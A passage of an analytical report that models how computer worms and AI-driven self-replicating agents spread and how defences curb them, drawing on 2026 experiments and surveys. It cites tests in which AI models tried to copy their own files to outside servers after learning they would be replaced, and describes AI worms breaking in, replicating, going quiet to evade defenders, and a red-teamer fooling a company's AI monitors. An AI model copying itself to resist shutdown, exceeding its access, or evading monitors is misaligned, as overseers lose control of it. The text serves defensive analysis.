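A new strain in a population without immunity causes a large epidemic, which pushes the susceptible share below the threshold for spread. The pathogen then dies out unless a mutant that escapes much of the immunity appears in time. The time available grows with the logarithm of the population, as it does for the 10,000 infected machines above. Yan and colleagues cite Zika in the Americas as a virus that did not escape, and the 2009 influenza strain as one that did.

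If the pathogen survives this first crash, new strains can keep replacing old ones for a long time. Large populations and frequent mutations make extinction less likely. A long range of cross-immunity makes it more likely, because each mutation then raises a strain's growth rate by only ln(R₀)/d, where R₀ is the reproduction number when everybody is susceptible and d is the range of cross-immunity. In this model, every line of strains eventually dies out by chance or splits into two lines that no longer share immunity, as influenza B did in the 1970s.

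A patch is like immunity with almost no range, since closing one hole seldom protects against an attack on another. By this analogy, worms should escape more easily than influenza does. Defences that block attacks on many holes at once correspond to immunity with a long range, which makes escape slow in the model.

A biological virus mutates at random, and most new mutants die out by chance even if they have an advantage. A worm's operator can instead choose a new way in, test it and send it to every infected machine within a day, as Hajime's did. But infecting more machines does not help the operator find new flaws in the way that infecting more people produces more mutants. It would help if each copy of the worm searched for flaws by itself.

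### Can the supply of flaws run out?

The supply of flaws would shrink if defenders found and fixed them faster than programmers created them. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for signs of this in ICAT, a public vulnerability database. If searching uses up the flaws in a given version of a program, discoveries in that version should become rarer with time. The data supported this only weakly. Even with assumptions that favoured depletion, the supply took at least about 2.5 years to halve, and the data were also consistent with no depletion at all. Serious flaws, if anything, ran out more slowly than others.

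Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, objected that this database was too unreliable to settle the matter. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security, and traced each of 140 flaws found over 7.5 years to the release that introduced it. Of these, 87 were already in the first version they studied. Developers fixed about eight of these old flaws per release in the first seven releases and four per release in the last eight, a statistically significant decline. The median old flaw still survived for at least 2.6 years.

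Both results are consistent with a stock of flaws that halves every few years, and the dispute is mainly about whether the data prove it. OpenBSD is a favourable case, because few systems have developers who search their own code so thoroughly. A decline in discoveries might also mean that fewer people were looking, and neither study could measure that effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people who fixed flaws in Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

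Longer records suggest that the supply of vulnerabilities shrinks slowly. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD for 22 years and the web browser Firefox for nine, and found that both became less vulnerable. But recent code was not necessarily safer than old code, so each new feature could bring new flaws. If the supply takes more than two years to halve, it is effectively constant for a worm that lasts a year or two.

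The flaws that AI models found in 2026 suggest that software contained many more flaws than human searchers had shown. Anthropic's public ledger grew by about 900 findings a month between late May and early September, then by nearly 6,000 a month until early November. If the search had been running out of flaws, it should have slowed down. But the increase probably reflects more or better searching, and a search that moves on to new programs can keep finding flaws even as the old programs run out of them.

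AI also weakens Rescorla's case against looking for flaws. Rescorla reasoned that publishing a flaw and its fix reduces the total harm only if

p · (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

where p is the chance that an attacker would have found the same flaw anyway, C_priv is the harm from attacks while the flaw is secret, and C_pub is the harm from attacks after publication. If the supply is vast and people search at random, p is close to zero and publication does more harm than good. But if attackers and defenders run similar models on the same code, they are likely to find many of the same flaws. Then p is high, and it pays for defenders to find them first. The benefit still depends on somebody writing the patch, which has lagged far behind the discoveries, and on owners installing it.

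### Defences that do not depend on the hole

A defence that stops a share of infection attempts, whatever weakness they use, slows spread through both current and future weaknesses. If such defences stopped 86% of the slow worm's attempts, it would die out even if every machine had a weakness it could use. For a worm like Code Red with daily cleaning, they would have to stop about 98%.

Exposing less software is the simplest of these defences. If the eight independent holes from the first example are in eight different services and owners switch off four of them, the pool falls from 14.9% to 7.8%. Unlike a patch, this also protects against flaws that attackers might later find in those services. Herwig and colleagues found that once Hajime is on a device, it also blocks several of the connections through which it and similar malware get in, presumably to keep rivals out.

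Stronger authentication closes a route that no patch can. A business can enforce complex passwords on all its computers from one place, as Batchelder and colleagues recommend, so a single administrator can quickly reduce the number of computers vulnerable through this route. Limiting what each login can do also matters, because Conficker could use an administrator's login even if the password was strong. Factory passwords on cameras and routers are harder to fix because nobody manages those devices centrally.

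Segmentation divides a network into parts that cannot freely connect to one another. This limits how many machines each copy of a worm can reach, though it does not remove any vulnerabilities. Suppose each segment has 50 machines and 15% of them are vulnerable, so a worm infects about 7.5 machines per segment. The outbreak dies out if each infected machine infects, on average, fewer than about 0.13 machines in other segments before somebody cleans it. Adding more ways in could raise the number of infected machines per segment to at most 50, which would lower the limit to 0.02.

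In practice, something usually crosses the boundaries between segments, as contractors' laptops and USB sticks did in the factory networks described earlier. A login that works everywhere also greatly weakens the separation. Batchelder and colleagues report that repeated infections often started from a computer in the organisation's backup system, where many companies relax security to improve performance.

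## What have experiments with AI-driven worms shown?

In 2026, researchers built worms that use an AI model to work out a way into each machine, and one of them spread through most of a test network without human help. It spread far more slowly than Code Red. The test networks had no defenders, and the researchers made sure every machine could be infected, so the results apply to an adaptive worm that meets no resistance.

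### A worm that picks its own way in

A team led from the University of Toronto ran the most complete test, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). The team's prototype worm runs on an open-weight AI model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, so no AI company can stop the worm by closing an account. The model needs a GPU, the type of processor that most AI software runs on, but only some infected machines must have one. Copies of the worm on other machines, such as cameras, send their requests to a machine with a GPU.

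The test network was cut off from the internet and contained 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and small connected devices. The researchers planted at least one weakness on each machine. Some were known software flaws, including the one WannaCry used, and others were bad settings, factory passwords and common mistakes in web applications. The worm started on one machine with no information about the rest, and ran for seven days in each of 15 trials.

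| Step | Average per trial | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the weakness | 31.3 weaknesses | 82% of attempts |
| Gain administrator control | 23.1 machines (70%) | 44% of attempts |
| Start a new copy of the worm | 20.4 machines (62%) | 88% of the machines it controlled |

(The paper gives 73.8% for the second step, which does not match its own count of machines.)

About two in five attempts on a machine ended in a new infection. The worm still reached 62% of the network because other copies went back to machines where an earlier attempt had failed. Results varied moderately between trials, with a standard deviation of 3.2 machines. The worm sometimes rewrote its own code, so the researchers did not rely on its logs alone and also checked each machine directly.

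In two-thirds of the failures to gain control, the AI model identified the weakness and chose a suitable method but wrote faulty attack code. Guan and colleagues therefore expect the success rate to rise as small AI models get better at programming.

The worm did about equally well against known software flaws (52%) and against bad settings and similar mistakes (55%). A software update would have fixed only the first kind. To fix the second, an owner would have had to change a password, correct a setting or repair a home-made application. Conficker spread through weak passwords, which patching does not fix, so Guan and colleagues overstate the case when they write that patching a worm's fixed set of flaws has so far been enough to interrupt its spread.

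The 88% success rate for starting new copies was due in large part to special tools, which the researchers wrote because the AI model kept making mistakes in that step. To save hardware, all the copies in the main trials shared one pool of GPUs, so none of them had to install the AI model on a newly infected machine. In a separate test with real GPUs, the whole installation succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

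### How fast was it, compared with Code Red?

The prototype took about five days to reach half of the network, while Code Red took about seven hours to reach half of its targets. Code Red also had to grow much more, because it started from one machine in 360,000 and the prototype started from one in about 33. In the SI model, growing from one machine in 33 to half of them in five days implies a spread rate of about 0.7 per day, or one doubling a day. Code Red's spread rate was 43 per day, about 60 times as high.

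However, the SI equation does not fit the prototype well. With this spread rate it predicts about 26 infected machines after seven days, but the average was 20.4. Guan and colleagues report that growth was linear at first and then slowed, whereas the SI model starts with exponential growth. If the worm infected about 3.3 machines a day from the start, the first copy must have caused almost all of the earliest infections, so the initial spread rate was about 3.3 per day, roughly a thirteenth of Code Red's.

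Two features of the test may have slowed the worm's growth. Copies reserved their targets so that no two attacked the same machine, and in such a small network some copies would soon have had nothing to attack. The shared GPUs may also have limited how many attacks could run at once, much as full networks limited Slammer's scanning. But Guan and colleagues point out that sharing may also have made the worm look faster than a real one, which might start with a single GPU and have to wait for it. A trial on 33 machines cannot show how the worm would grow among thousands.

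Code Red spent most of its time trying addresses where there was nothing to infect, whereas the prototype found its neighbours easily but needed hundreds of requests to the AI model for each machine it attacked. Every machine in the test had a weakness. If only one in ten did, the worm would waste most of its effort on machines it could not enter and would spread more slowly, unless it could recognise those machines quickly. Patching some machines would then help protect their neighbours from an adaptive worm, much as it does against a worm that scans at random.

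### An open network and a worm that did not hide

The network in the Toronto experiment was easy to attack, with no antivirus software or active firewalls, and every machine could reach every other. In their answers to common questions, Guan and colleagues call it a worst case and say that even basic segmentation would substantially limit the worm's reach. They defend the design on the grounds that they were testing whether an AI model could reason its way into many different machines, which does not require the machines to be hard to find or well guarded.

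Guan and colleagues also deliberately left concealment out of the prototype, to make the work less useful to criminals, and it left traces that ordinary monitoring could detect. They warn that an attacker could add concealment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a study of hidden attacks on AI systems, treats the result as stronger evidence that the worm could adapt than that it could operate covertly. It also notes that patching, network segmentation, isolating machines and cancelling stolen logins would still cut the worm's routes.

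Both points seem right. The test is good evidence that an adaptive worm can work, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many machines one would infect in a company with a security team.

Another untested weakness is the worm's dependence on GPUs. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having one, and a copy that cannot reach a GPU cannot plan an attack. Guan and colleagues argue that removing some infected machines would not stop the worm, because the remaining copies would send their requests elsewhere. But in the main trials the copies sent their requests to the researchers' shared pool, which stayed on throughout. Defenders who found and disconnected the machines with GPUs might stop many copies at once, provided the worm had no GPUs outside the network.

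### Flaws published after the AI model's training

An AI model's built-in knowledge ends when its training does, so Guan and colleagues tested whether their worm could exploit flaws published later. They added three machines with flaws published in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended, and gave the worm access to public information about them. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Against two of the flaws, a single document with published instructions was enough for the worm to succeed in 28 of 40 attempts.

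Guan and colleagues say that the worm could incorporate a new flaw within hours of its publication. That estimate covers only how quickly someone could add the information, and it depends on enough detail being published. The trials did not time the whole path from an announcement to an infection. A delay of hours is still plausible, since attacks on Heartbleed began within a day in 2014 without help from AI. An adaptive worm could also use the new flaw immediately from machines it already controls, as Hajime did after its operator's updates.

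### Copying the AI model itself

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that tests what AI systems can do, published a narrower experiment in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). In each trial, the researchers told an AI model to break into one server and install a working AI model on it. The server ran a web application with a single easy flaw and no other defences. A trial counted as a success if the newly installed model answered requests.

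| AI model doing the work | Released | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes in all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
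| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | not given here | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | not given here | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The success rate of Anthropic's Claude models rose from 6% to 81% between releases nine months apart. Each model had only 36 trials, so the later model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%, but chance cannot explain a rise of this size. The models improved mostly at installing the AI model and getting the copy running, since all of them broke into the server fairly often. In the Toronto trials, breaking in was the harder step, probably because the researchers had built tools for the copying.

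In these trials, only the Qwen models installed copies of themselves, so their rates are the relevant ones for a worm that has to carry its own AI model. The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, because their own files stay on their companies' computers.

Air and colleagues also showed that a copy can make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada with a single instruction, and it spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India, using a different weakness each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per server. That is not far from Code Red's pace of one new infection every 33 minutes at the start of its outbreak, but the comparison favors the AI model because it already had the address of each next server, and the timing comes from one chain in which every step worked.

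Most attempts fail, so the branching process used for the early phase of an outbreak is a better guide to whether such a chain would last. If every copy made one attempt at a 33% success rate, it would have 0.33 offspring on average, and the line would certainly die out. To average more than one, a copy would need more than three attempts before somebody cleaned its machine. In a series of tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9% for the second server and 6% for the third, and at 6% a copy would need about 17 attempts. Low success rates hardly matter for fixed worms, which make thousands of attempts an hour. A worm that takes most of an hour per attempt would keep spreading only if owners were slow to clean their machines.

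Watkins, one of the outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, pointed out that copying a full AI model is very different from copying a small worm. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. The Slammer worm was 404 bytes, many millions of times smaller.

This objection is strong for the largest AI models but weaker for small ones. Watkins thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself. But Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 in these tests while running on one GPU, and the Toronto design puts the AI model only on machines that can run it. Those machines would still receive an unusually large transfer, which defenders could look for.

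### Household devices

Anthropic asked whether a worm could run without powerful hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman reported that small AI models might be months away from copying themselves across cheap connected devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens. They based this on several tests, each covering part of the process.

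The first concerned setting up an AI model on unfamiliar hardware, where one wrong software version can stop the installation. An AI model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) succeeded on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Later copies did better when they inherited notes and code from earlier ones. According to ifanr's *AI学会「寄生繁殖」了，Anthropic 用 15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), their success rate at this step rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. Asking a stronger AI model for help made no difference, because the smaller model often did not know what to ask.

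A second test showed that cheap devices can run a fairly capable AI model, though very slowly. Researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). It produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly one word every three or four seconds. People, not the AI model, set up this arrangement.

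The third test most closely resembled a worm. The researchers put an AI model on a simulated network of eight cloud computers that resembled Android devices and instructed it to spread to the others. Among the open-weight models, only GLM-5.2, a larger one from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. But it installed a much smaller model on them, with 8 billion parameters, according to Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). Small models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in a row.

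The only AI models that could complete the process were too large for the devices. Zhou and Freeman expect small AI models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, which ifanr gives as 13.7 points a year on an index of general ability. The forecast therefore assumes that a small model with the same general score as GLM-5.2 would copy itself equally well. This is plausible, but the tests did not establish it.

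Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that they had told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Zhou and Freeman had described the tests as simplified. *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, mentions that they had removed some security steps. They also cited earlier work in which AI agents had broken into machines and copied an AI model.

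Kurtzer is right that this test provides little evidence about breaking in. The Toronto and Palisade experiments provide some, but they used AI models that need far more powerful hardware than a TV box. The instruction to spread matters less, because anyone who released a worm would give it the same instruction.

Even if it worked, a worm on such devices would be slow. ifanr reports that the 9-billion-parameter model, running at the speed of the TV boxes, would need an estimated 28 to 51 hours for one installation. Zhou and Freeman estimate that the worm would take days to double. A worm that doubled every three days would spread as fast as the hypothetical slow worm in the earlier examples, which dies out without patching if infections last less than 4.3 days on average.

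Owners of household devices may not manage that. In the Mirai quarantine trial, about a quarter of the customers who got no warning were not rid of the infection for good after two weeks, so the average infection probably lasted longer than 4.3 days. Mirai also disappears when a device restarts, and nobody knows whether an AI-driven worm would.

Restarts would also cause problems for an AI model spread over many boxes. Half of Hajime's infections ended within about five hours. If TV boxes dropped out at the same steady rate, a group of 15 would lose its first member after about half an hour on average, far sooner than it could finish one installation. The group would need a way to constantly replace lost members.

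The numbers could still be large. Kimwolf, a real botnet made up mostly of such boxes and cheap routers, had more than 2 million devices at its peak. The researchers estimate that this would be enough to run about 133,000 copies of the AI model, with the combined computing power of only about 40 high-end GPUs. The copies could not do much at once, but defenders would have to clean up the devices one by one.

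### How much damage might AI-built worms cause?

AI could also help people write ordinary worms, whose method of breaking in is fixed. Halstead and Righetti, of the research centre GovAI, surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records about this between July 2025 and January 2026, in rounds of 17 to 21 respondents. They use the term "elite exploit" for an attack method that works on widely used software without a user's help and gives the attacker extensive control. They and the respondents broadly agreed that developing one is much harder than the rest of the work needed to make a destructive worm.

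Respondents compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which it let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They assumed the AI model was open-weight and had no safeguards.

| Estimate | Effect of the AI scenario |
|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 | roughly tripled (median) |
| Expected damage from all destructive worms in 2026 | two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars (median) |
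| Expected damage from the year's first major worm, calculated from a risk model | about $1–10 billion a year higher |

Halstead and Righetti ask readers to treat these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, because the sample was small and the evidence for many of the inputs was fragmentary. Respondents disagreed considerably about how willing states are to release such worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. The respondents had read an interim version of Halstead and Righetti's analysis, which may explain some of their agreement on the overall size of the risk.

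The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Both estimates predate Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider them conservative. Halstead and Righetti did not think AI had reached this level when they wrote, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available.

The survey also covered two ways to reduce the risk: keeping the AI model behind a company's safeguards, or giving trusted defenders access four months before everyone else. The median respondent thought either would help, but estimates of how much varied widely, and several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough. Maintainers' slow progress on the flaws Mythos found supports those doubts.

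These estimates do not cover the type of worm tested in Toronto. A fixed worm needs a rare exploit that works on a great many machines, and the shortage of such exploits has limited destructive worms. The prototype used common weaknesses that differed from machine to machine, so this shortage would not limit it in the same way.

### Spread against patching and cleaning

No owner patched or cleaned a machine during any of these experiments, and the survey did not measure spread. There is therefore no measured reproduction number for an AI-driven worm, and no evidence of how long one would last once people began removing it.

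The Toronto result gives a rough idea of how quickly infected machines would have to be cleaned. With a spread rate of 0.7 per day, the outbreak would shrink if infections lasted less than about 35 hours on average, even if nobody patched anything. With the higher estimate of 3.3 per day, the limit would be about 7 hours. Both limits are much easier to meet than the 33 minutes for Code Red. But Guan and colleagues expect surviving copies to reinfect cleaned machines, which is likely if owners remove the worm without fixing the weakness it used.

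The uncertainty about the spread rate matters even more for patching. Suppose the worm uses only one newly published flaw, nobody cleans infected machines, and every owner eventually patches. At the lower spread rate, an outbreak that began on the day of publication would grow about 400-fold if the number of unpatched machines halved every six days. It would grow only three- to sevenfold if that number halved as quickly as it did after Heartbleed. At the higher spread rate, the outbreak would grow more than a hundredfold even if patching was as fast as after Heartbleed. Real outbreaks would be larger, because some owners never patch and an adaptive worm can break in by other means.

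One projection does include cleaning, but for a different type of attack. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes malicious instructions that AI agents pass to one another in messages. Its epidemic model assumes that 5% of infected agents are cleaned in each round of contacts, which gives a reproduction number of 21 to 32 and leaves at least 95% of agents infected. At a cleaning rate of 50%, the same formula would still leave 37% to 58% infected. These results depend on cleaning rates that nobody measured. They also depend on the assumption that a cleaned agent can immediately be reinfected, which excludes patching from the model.

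Guan and colleagues plan to publish their test network and let vetted researchers apply for access to the worm. Those researchers could patch and clean machines at set rates during a trial and count how many infections remain.

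## Which assumptions of the worm models fail for an AI acting on its own?

The AI-driven worms of 2026 spread because researchers told them to. In an interview with the news agency AFP, published by eNCA as *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, said that an attacker's AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) can replicate after its launch, but a human still launches it.

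The worm models fit malware whose operator has gone fairly well. An AI system with no operator could break four of their assumptions: that copies run only on infected machines, that the spread rate does not improve, that the malware does not react to defenders, and that nobody adds new ways to break in once the operator has gone. It would also need things that Code Red did not, which gives defenders more ways to stop it.

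No AI system had fully escaped human control as of October 2026, as Sourbut explains in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026). But AI agents had already broken into other people's systems and out of their own containment, and Sourbut thinks a full escape may be near.

The usual argument that an AI might try to escape is instrumental convergence. More resources and a lower risk of shutdown help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals might seek both. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, applies this argument to agents that nobody can shut down. Some tests support the argument. Air and colleagues cite one in which more than half of the AI models tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computer cluster. In another, models sometimes tried to copy their own files to outside servers after learning they would be replaced.

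Those situations were staged. METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, knew of no agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios (*Progress Report*, 2026).

### Rogue replication

In 2024, METR introduced "rogue replication", a threat model in which AI systems can acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and can evade shutdown. Breaking into machines is only one way to acquire those resources.

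AI companies have since given this ability less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it in 2024 to a checkpoint that did not require them, and removed it from its safety thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up releases. The ability improved over the same period, including a jump from 6% to 81% in Air and colleagues' own trials.

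### Copies that need no vulnerable machine

In the SIR model, patching works by lowering s, the share of machines still vulnerable. A copy on a rented server doesn't need a vulnerable machine, so s drops out of the equation. If there are n copies, each sets up new ones at rate σ, and copies disappear at rate τ, then

dn/dt = (σ − τ)·n

and the reproduction number is σ/τ. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, state the same condition in words: such a population persists if it replicates faster than others take it down. However many machines owners patch, neither σ nor τ changes.

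Money limits these copies instead. Qu and colleagues require an agent's expected income to cover the cost of running its AI model, renting servers, using other services, paying transaction fees and repeating failed work. The evidence that any agent can do this is thin. They cite one agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and another system that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. Because the figures come from separate systems, they don't show that either one breaks even. Qu and colleagues also cite a test in which the best agents completed only 2.5% of freelance jobs, but that result dates from 2025 and AI models have improved much since.

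Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) simulated a population of this kind in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*. The servers share freely licensed videos, pay their own rent in Bitcoin and rent more servers when they can afford to. They follow fixed rules and use no AI model. A starting sum of €10,000 produced 33 servers within 25 days, and the last expired on day 153. At €98 a month per server, €10,000 pays for about 102 server-months, or about three months each for 33 servers.

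With an income, the population stayed between roughly 40 and 80 servers for 510 days. But Dogariu and Pouwelse set that income at ten times the rent, partly because their simulated payment network lost about half of the payments. The result shows that the mechanics work, but not whether anyone would pay for the service. The population grew from one server to about 70 in the first 60 days, doubling about every ten days, roughly a third of the speed of the slow worm in earlier examples. At that rate, it would have shrunk if hosting companies had shut servers down after less than two weeks on average, but nobody in the simulation tried to shut them down.

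In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined whether an AI model could do the renting, using tests that split replication into four abilities: getting hold of a model's files, installing them on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access for a long time. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues report in *RepliBench* that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on the hardest versions of nine of them. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a success rate of 7% per attempt is enough to pass 50%.

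The models were good at renting servers and making cryptocurrency payments. They were poor at setting up copies that kept running, and every one failed the identity check, a simplified version of the ones banks use. AISI predicted in its *RepliBench* announcement that better image generators would soon let models pass this check. It also explained that a model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but one that passes them all might still fail to put the steps together. These results are well over a year old.

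An agent could instead steal computing power. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, reported on a malicious agent that looked for exposed AI models to hijack and recruited other agents to mine cryptocurrency. The worm models apply again here, because owners can shrink the pool of exposed systems. But the agent could also use the proceeds to rent servers, which owners of vulnerable machines cannot do anything about.

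### A spread rate that improves

The SIR model gives every copy the same spread rate throughout an outbreak. Copies that learned from failed attempts could raise it, and an outbreak that was dying out might then recover. If the reproduction number starts at 0.5, infections last 30 days on average, and learning doubles the spread rate every 90 days, the number of copies falls for 90 days to about 43% of its starting value and then grows.

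Faster cleaning removes most of this danger. If infections last three days instead of 30, the reproduction number falls to 0.05, and 10,000 infected machines fall to about one within a month. Even if the spread rate kept doubling, it would need more than a year to match the cleaning rate.

Some evidence suggests that copies can learn. In Anthropic's tests on cheap devices, later copies that inherited notes from earlier ones were better at installing an AI model, though that was only one step of the process. About two in five of the Toronto prototype's attempts already succeeded, so learning to succeed every time would make it spread only about two and a half times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from faster attempts or a wider choice of targets. Qu and colleagues add that agents that modify themselves often get worse at things they could do before.

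Copies could also improve without learning, if the ones that reproduce fastest leave the most descendants. Dogariu and Pouwelse gave each server a "caution" setting that changed slightly from parent to child. While money was coming in, less cautious servers reproduced about 50% faster, and they did not die sooner when the money stopped. They conclude that selection favoured low caution. Their own counts don't clearly support this, since by day 450 43% of the servers were in the most cautious third of the range and 40% were in the least cautious third.

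### Copies that react to defenders

In the worm models, owners clean and patch machines at rates that do not depend on what the malware does. This assumption already failed for Conficker, which interfered with security products on the machines it infected. An AI could react to much more of what defenders do, for example by going quiet while they search for it.

Going quiet has a cost that the models make clear. Suppose that a copy is active for a share f of the time, that it can spread only while active, and that defenders notice it only then, at rate γ₁. Restarts, reinstallation and replacement remove it at rate γ₀ whether it is active or not. Its reproduction number is

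R = f·k·s / (f·γ₁ + γ₀)

If a copy can spread and be detected only while it is active, one that is inactive 90% of the time spreads a tenth as fast as one that is always active. Its reproduction number is also about 8% lower if defenders would find an always-active copy in ten days on average and other causes would remove it in 1,000. Inactivity therefore cannot keep a population of copies from dying out when its reproduction number is already below 1.

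Going quiet can still give an AI more time, which matters if new ways to break in keep appearing. It would also mislead defenders who judge their progress by counting infected machines. Network telescopes and sinkholes would miss the quiet ones, so a falling count would no longer be good evidence that fewer machines are infected.

Measurements so far suggest that AI agents are not good at replicating on their own. In late 2025, METR judged it very unlikely that agents developed over the next six months could "acquire, maintain and defend the resources" needed for rogue replication. It reasoned that agents do worse in messy real conditions than in tests, and that rogue agents would also face police and fraud investigators.

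That forecast has since expired. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR found the agents notably weaker at stealth and at predicting what an adversary would do than at engineering.

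METR expected such deployments to become much more robust within months, and planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its conclusions also depend on what the companies agreed to share, and any company could have withdrawn without public notice.

The setting favoured the defenders too, because a company controls the computers its agents run on and can read their reasoning. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. An AI model writes such notes as it reasons, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors, but nobody would be reading those notes on a stranger's infected computer.

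### New ways in without an operator

Conficker gained no new ways to infect machines after its operators abandoned it. An AI that found new vulnerabilities itself could keep enlarging the pool of machines open to infection, and more copies would find vulnerabilities faster. The slow worm needed about 13 new vulnerabilities a year to keep spreading, each initially present on a tenth of machines. If each copy of the AI found one such vulnerability per hundred years of running, 1,300 copies would find 13 a year, provided they found different ones. A small population of copies would die out where a large one would persist, so acting early would help defenders more than the ordinary models predict.

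Existing prototypes do not yet find new flaws themselves. Guan and colleagues state that the Toronto worm did not look for undiscovered flaws. Such a worm does not need an operator to write attack code, but unless it relies on weak passwords or bad settings, it still needs somebody else to find and publish new flaws.

A shared source of updates can also be a weakness. Every server in Dogariu and Pouwelse's design checks one code repository each minute and installs whatever it finds, without verifying who wrote it. Anyone who took over the repository's account could switch off the whole population, much as police used Emotet's own servers to remove it. Defenders could not do this to copies that each rewrote their own code, but those copies would also have no way to share an improvement or undo a mistake.

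### What an AI needs that an ordinary worm does not

A copy that carries its own AI model needs a machine powerful enough to run it, so fewer machines can be infected even before any are patched. Suppose that one vulnerable machine in 50 has a suitable processor and the worm cannot tell which until it has broken in. The higher estimate of the Toronto prototype's spread rate, 3.3 a day, would fall to 0.066, and the outbreak would shrink if infections lasted less than about 15 days. Sharing processors between machines, as the Toronto worm does, avoids much of this reduction but makes every copy depend on a few machines.

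An AI model with 27 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes. Copying it takes a little over an hour at 100 megabits a second, which is short compared with the seven hours or more that the Toronto prototype took per new infection. On a home connection that uploads at a tenth of that speed, copying would take 12 hours and slow the worm noticeably. File size probably has a larger effect on γ than on speed, because so large a transfer is conspicuous. In some of the trials by Air and colleagues, agents downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, instead of copying it from the first machine. This avoids the unusual upload but relies on a company that could refuse the download.

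The models can also include noise. If a copy succeeds in a share p of its attempts, and defenders find and remove it with probability q after each attempt, it infects p/q machines on average. The outbreak shrinks when q is larger than p. Defenders would have to catch a copy of the Toronto prototype after about two in every five attempts. At the 6% success rate in Palisade's longer chains, they would have to catch a copy after one in 17 attempts.

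A copy of Code Red needed about 11,900 tries for each new infection, so catching it once in that many tries would have been enough to end the outbreak. Each attempt by an AI-driven worm is easier to notice, but defenders get far fewer attempts to notice. Their main advantage is that they have more time to respond, though Guan and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as hardware improves and AI models become more efficient. They did not measure q in any of their trials.

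An AI acting on its own may also depend on outside companies. An agent that uses a commercial AI model stops when the company closes its account, and one on a rented server stops when the host does the same. The worm models assume that owners clean their machines independently of one another. A hosting company can remove every copy among its customers at once, which could end an outbreak even if the reproduction number was well above 1 the day before. Qu and colleagues note that if a population of agents shares one cryptocurrency wallet, whoever controls the wallet can cut off its funds. They expect such designs to appear early because they let the developer collect the profits.

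None of these measures works against an open-weight model on stolen hardware. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that when agents from many organisations work together, no party has the authority to shut down a population spread across all those organisations. Some copies might also keep running after their owners think they have switched everything off.

### If copies were already everywhere

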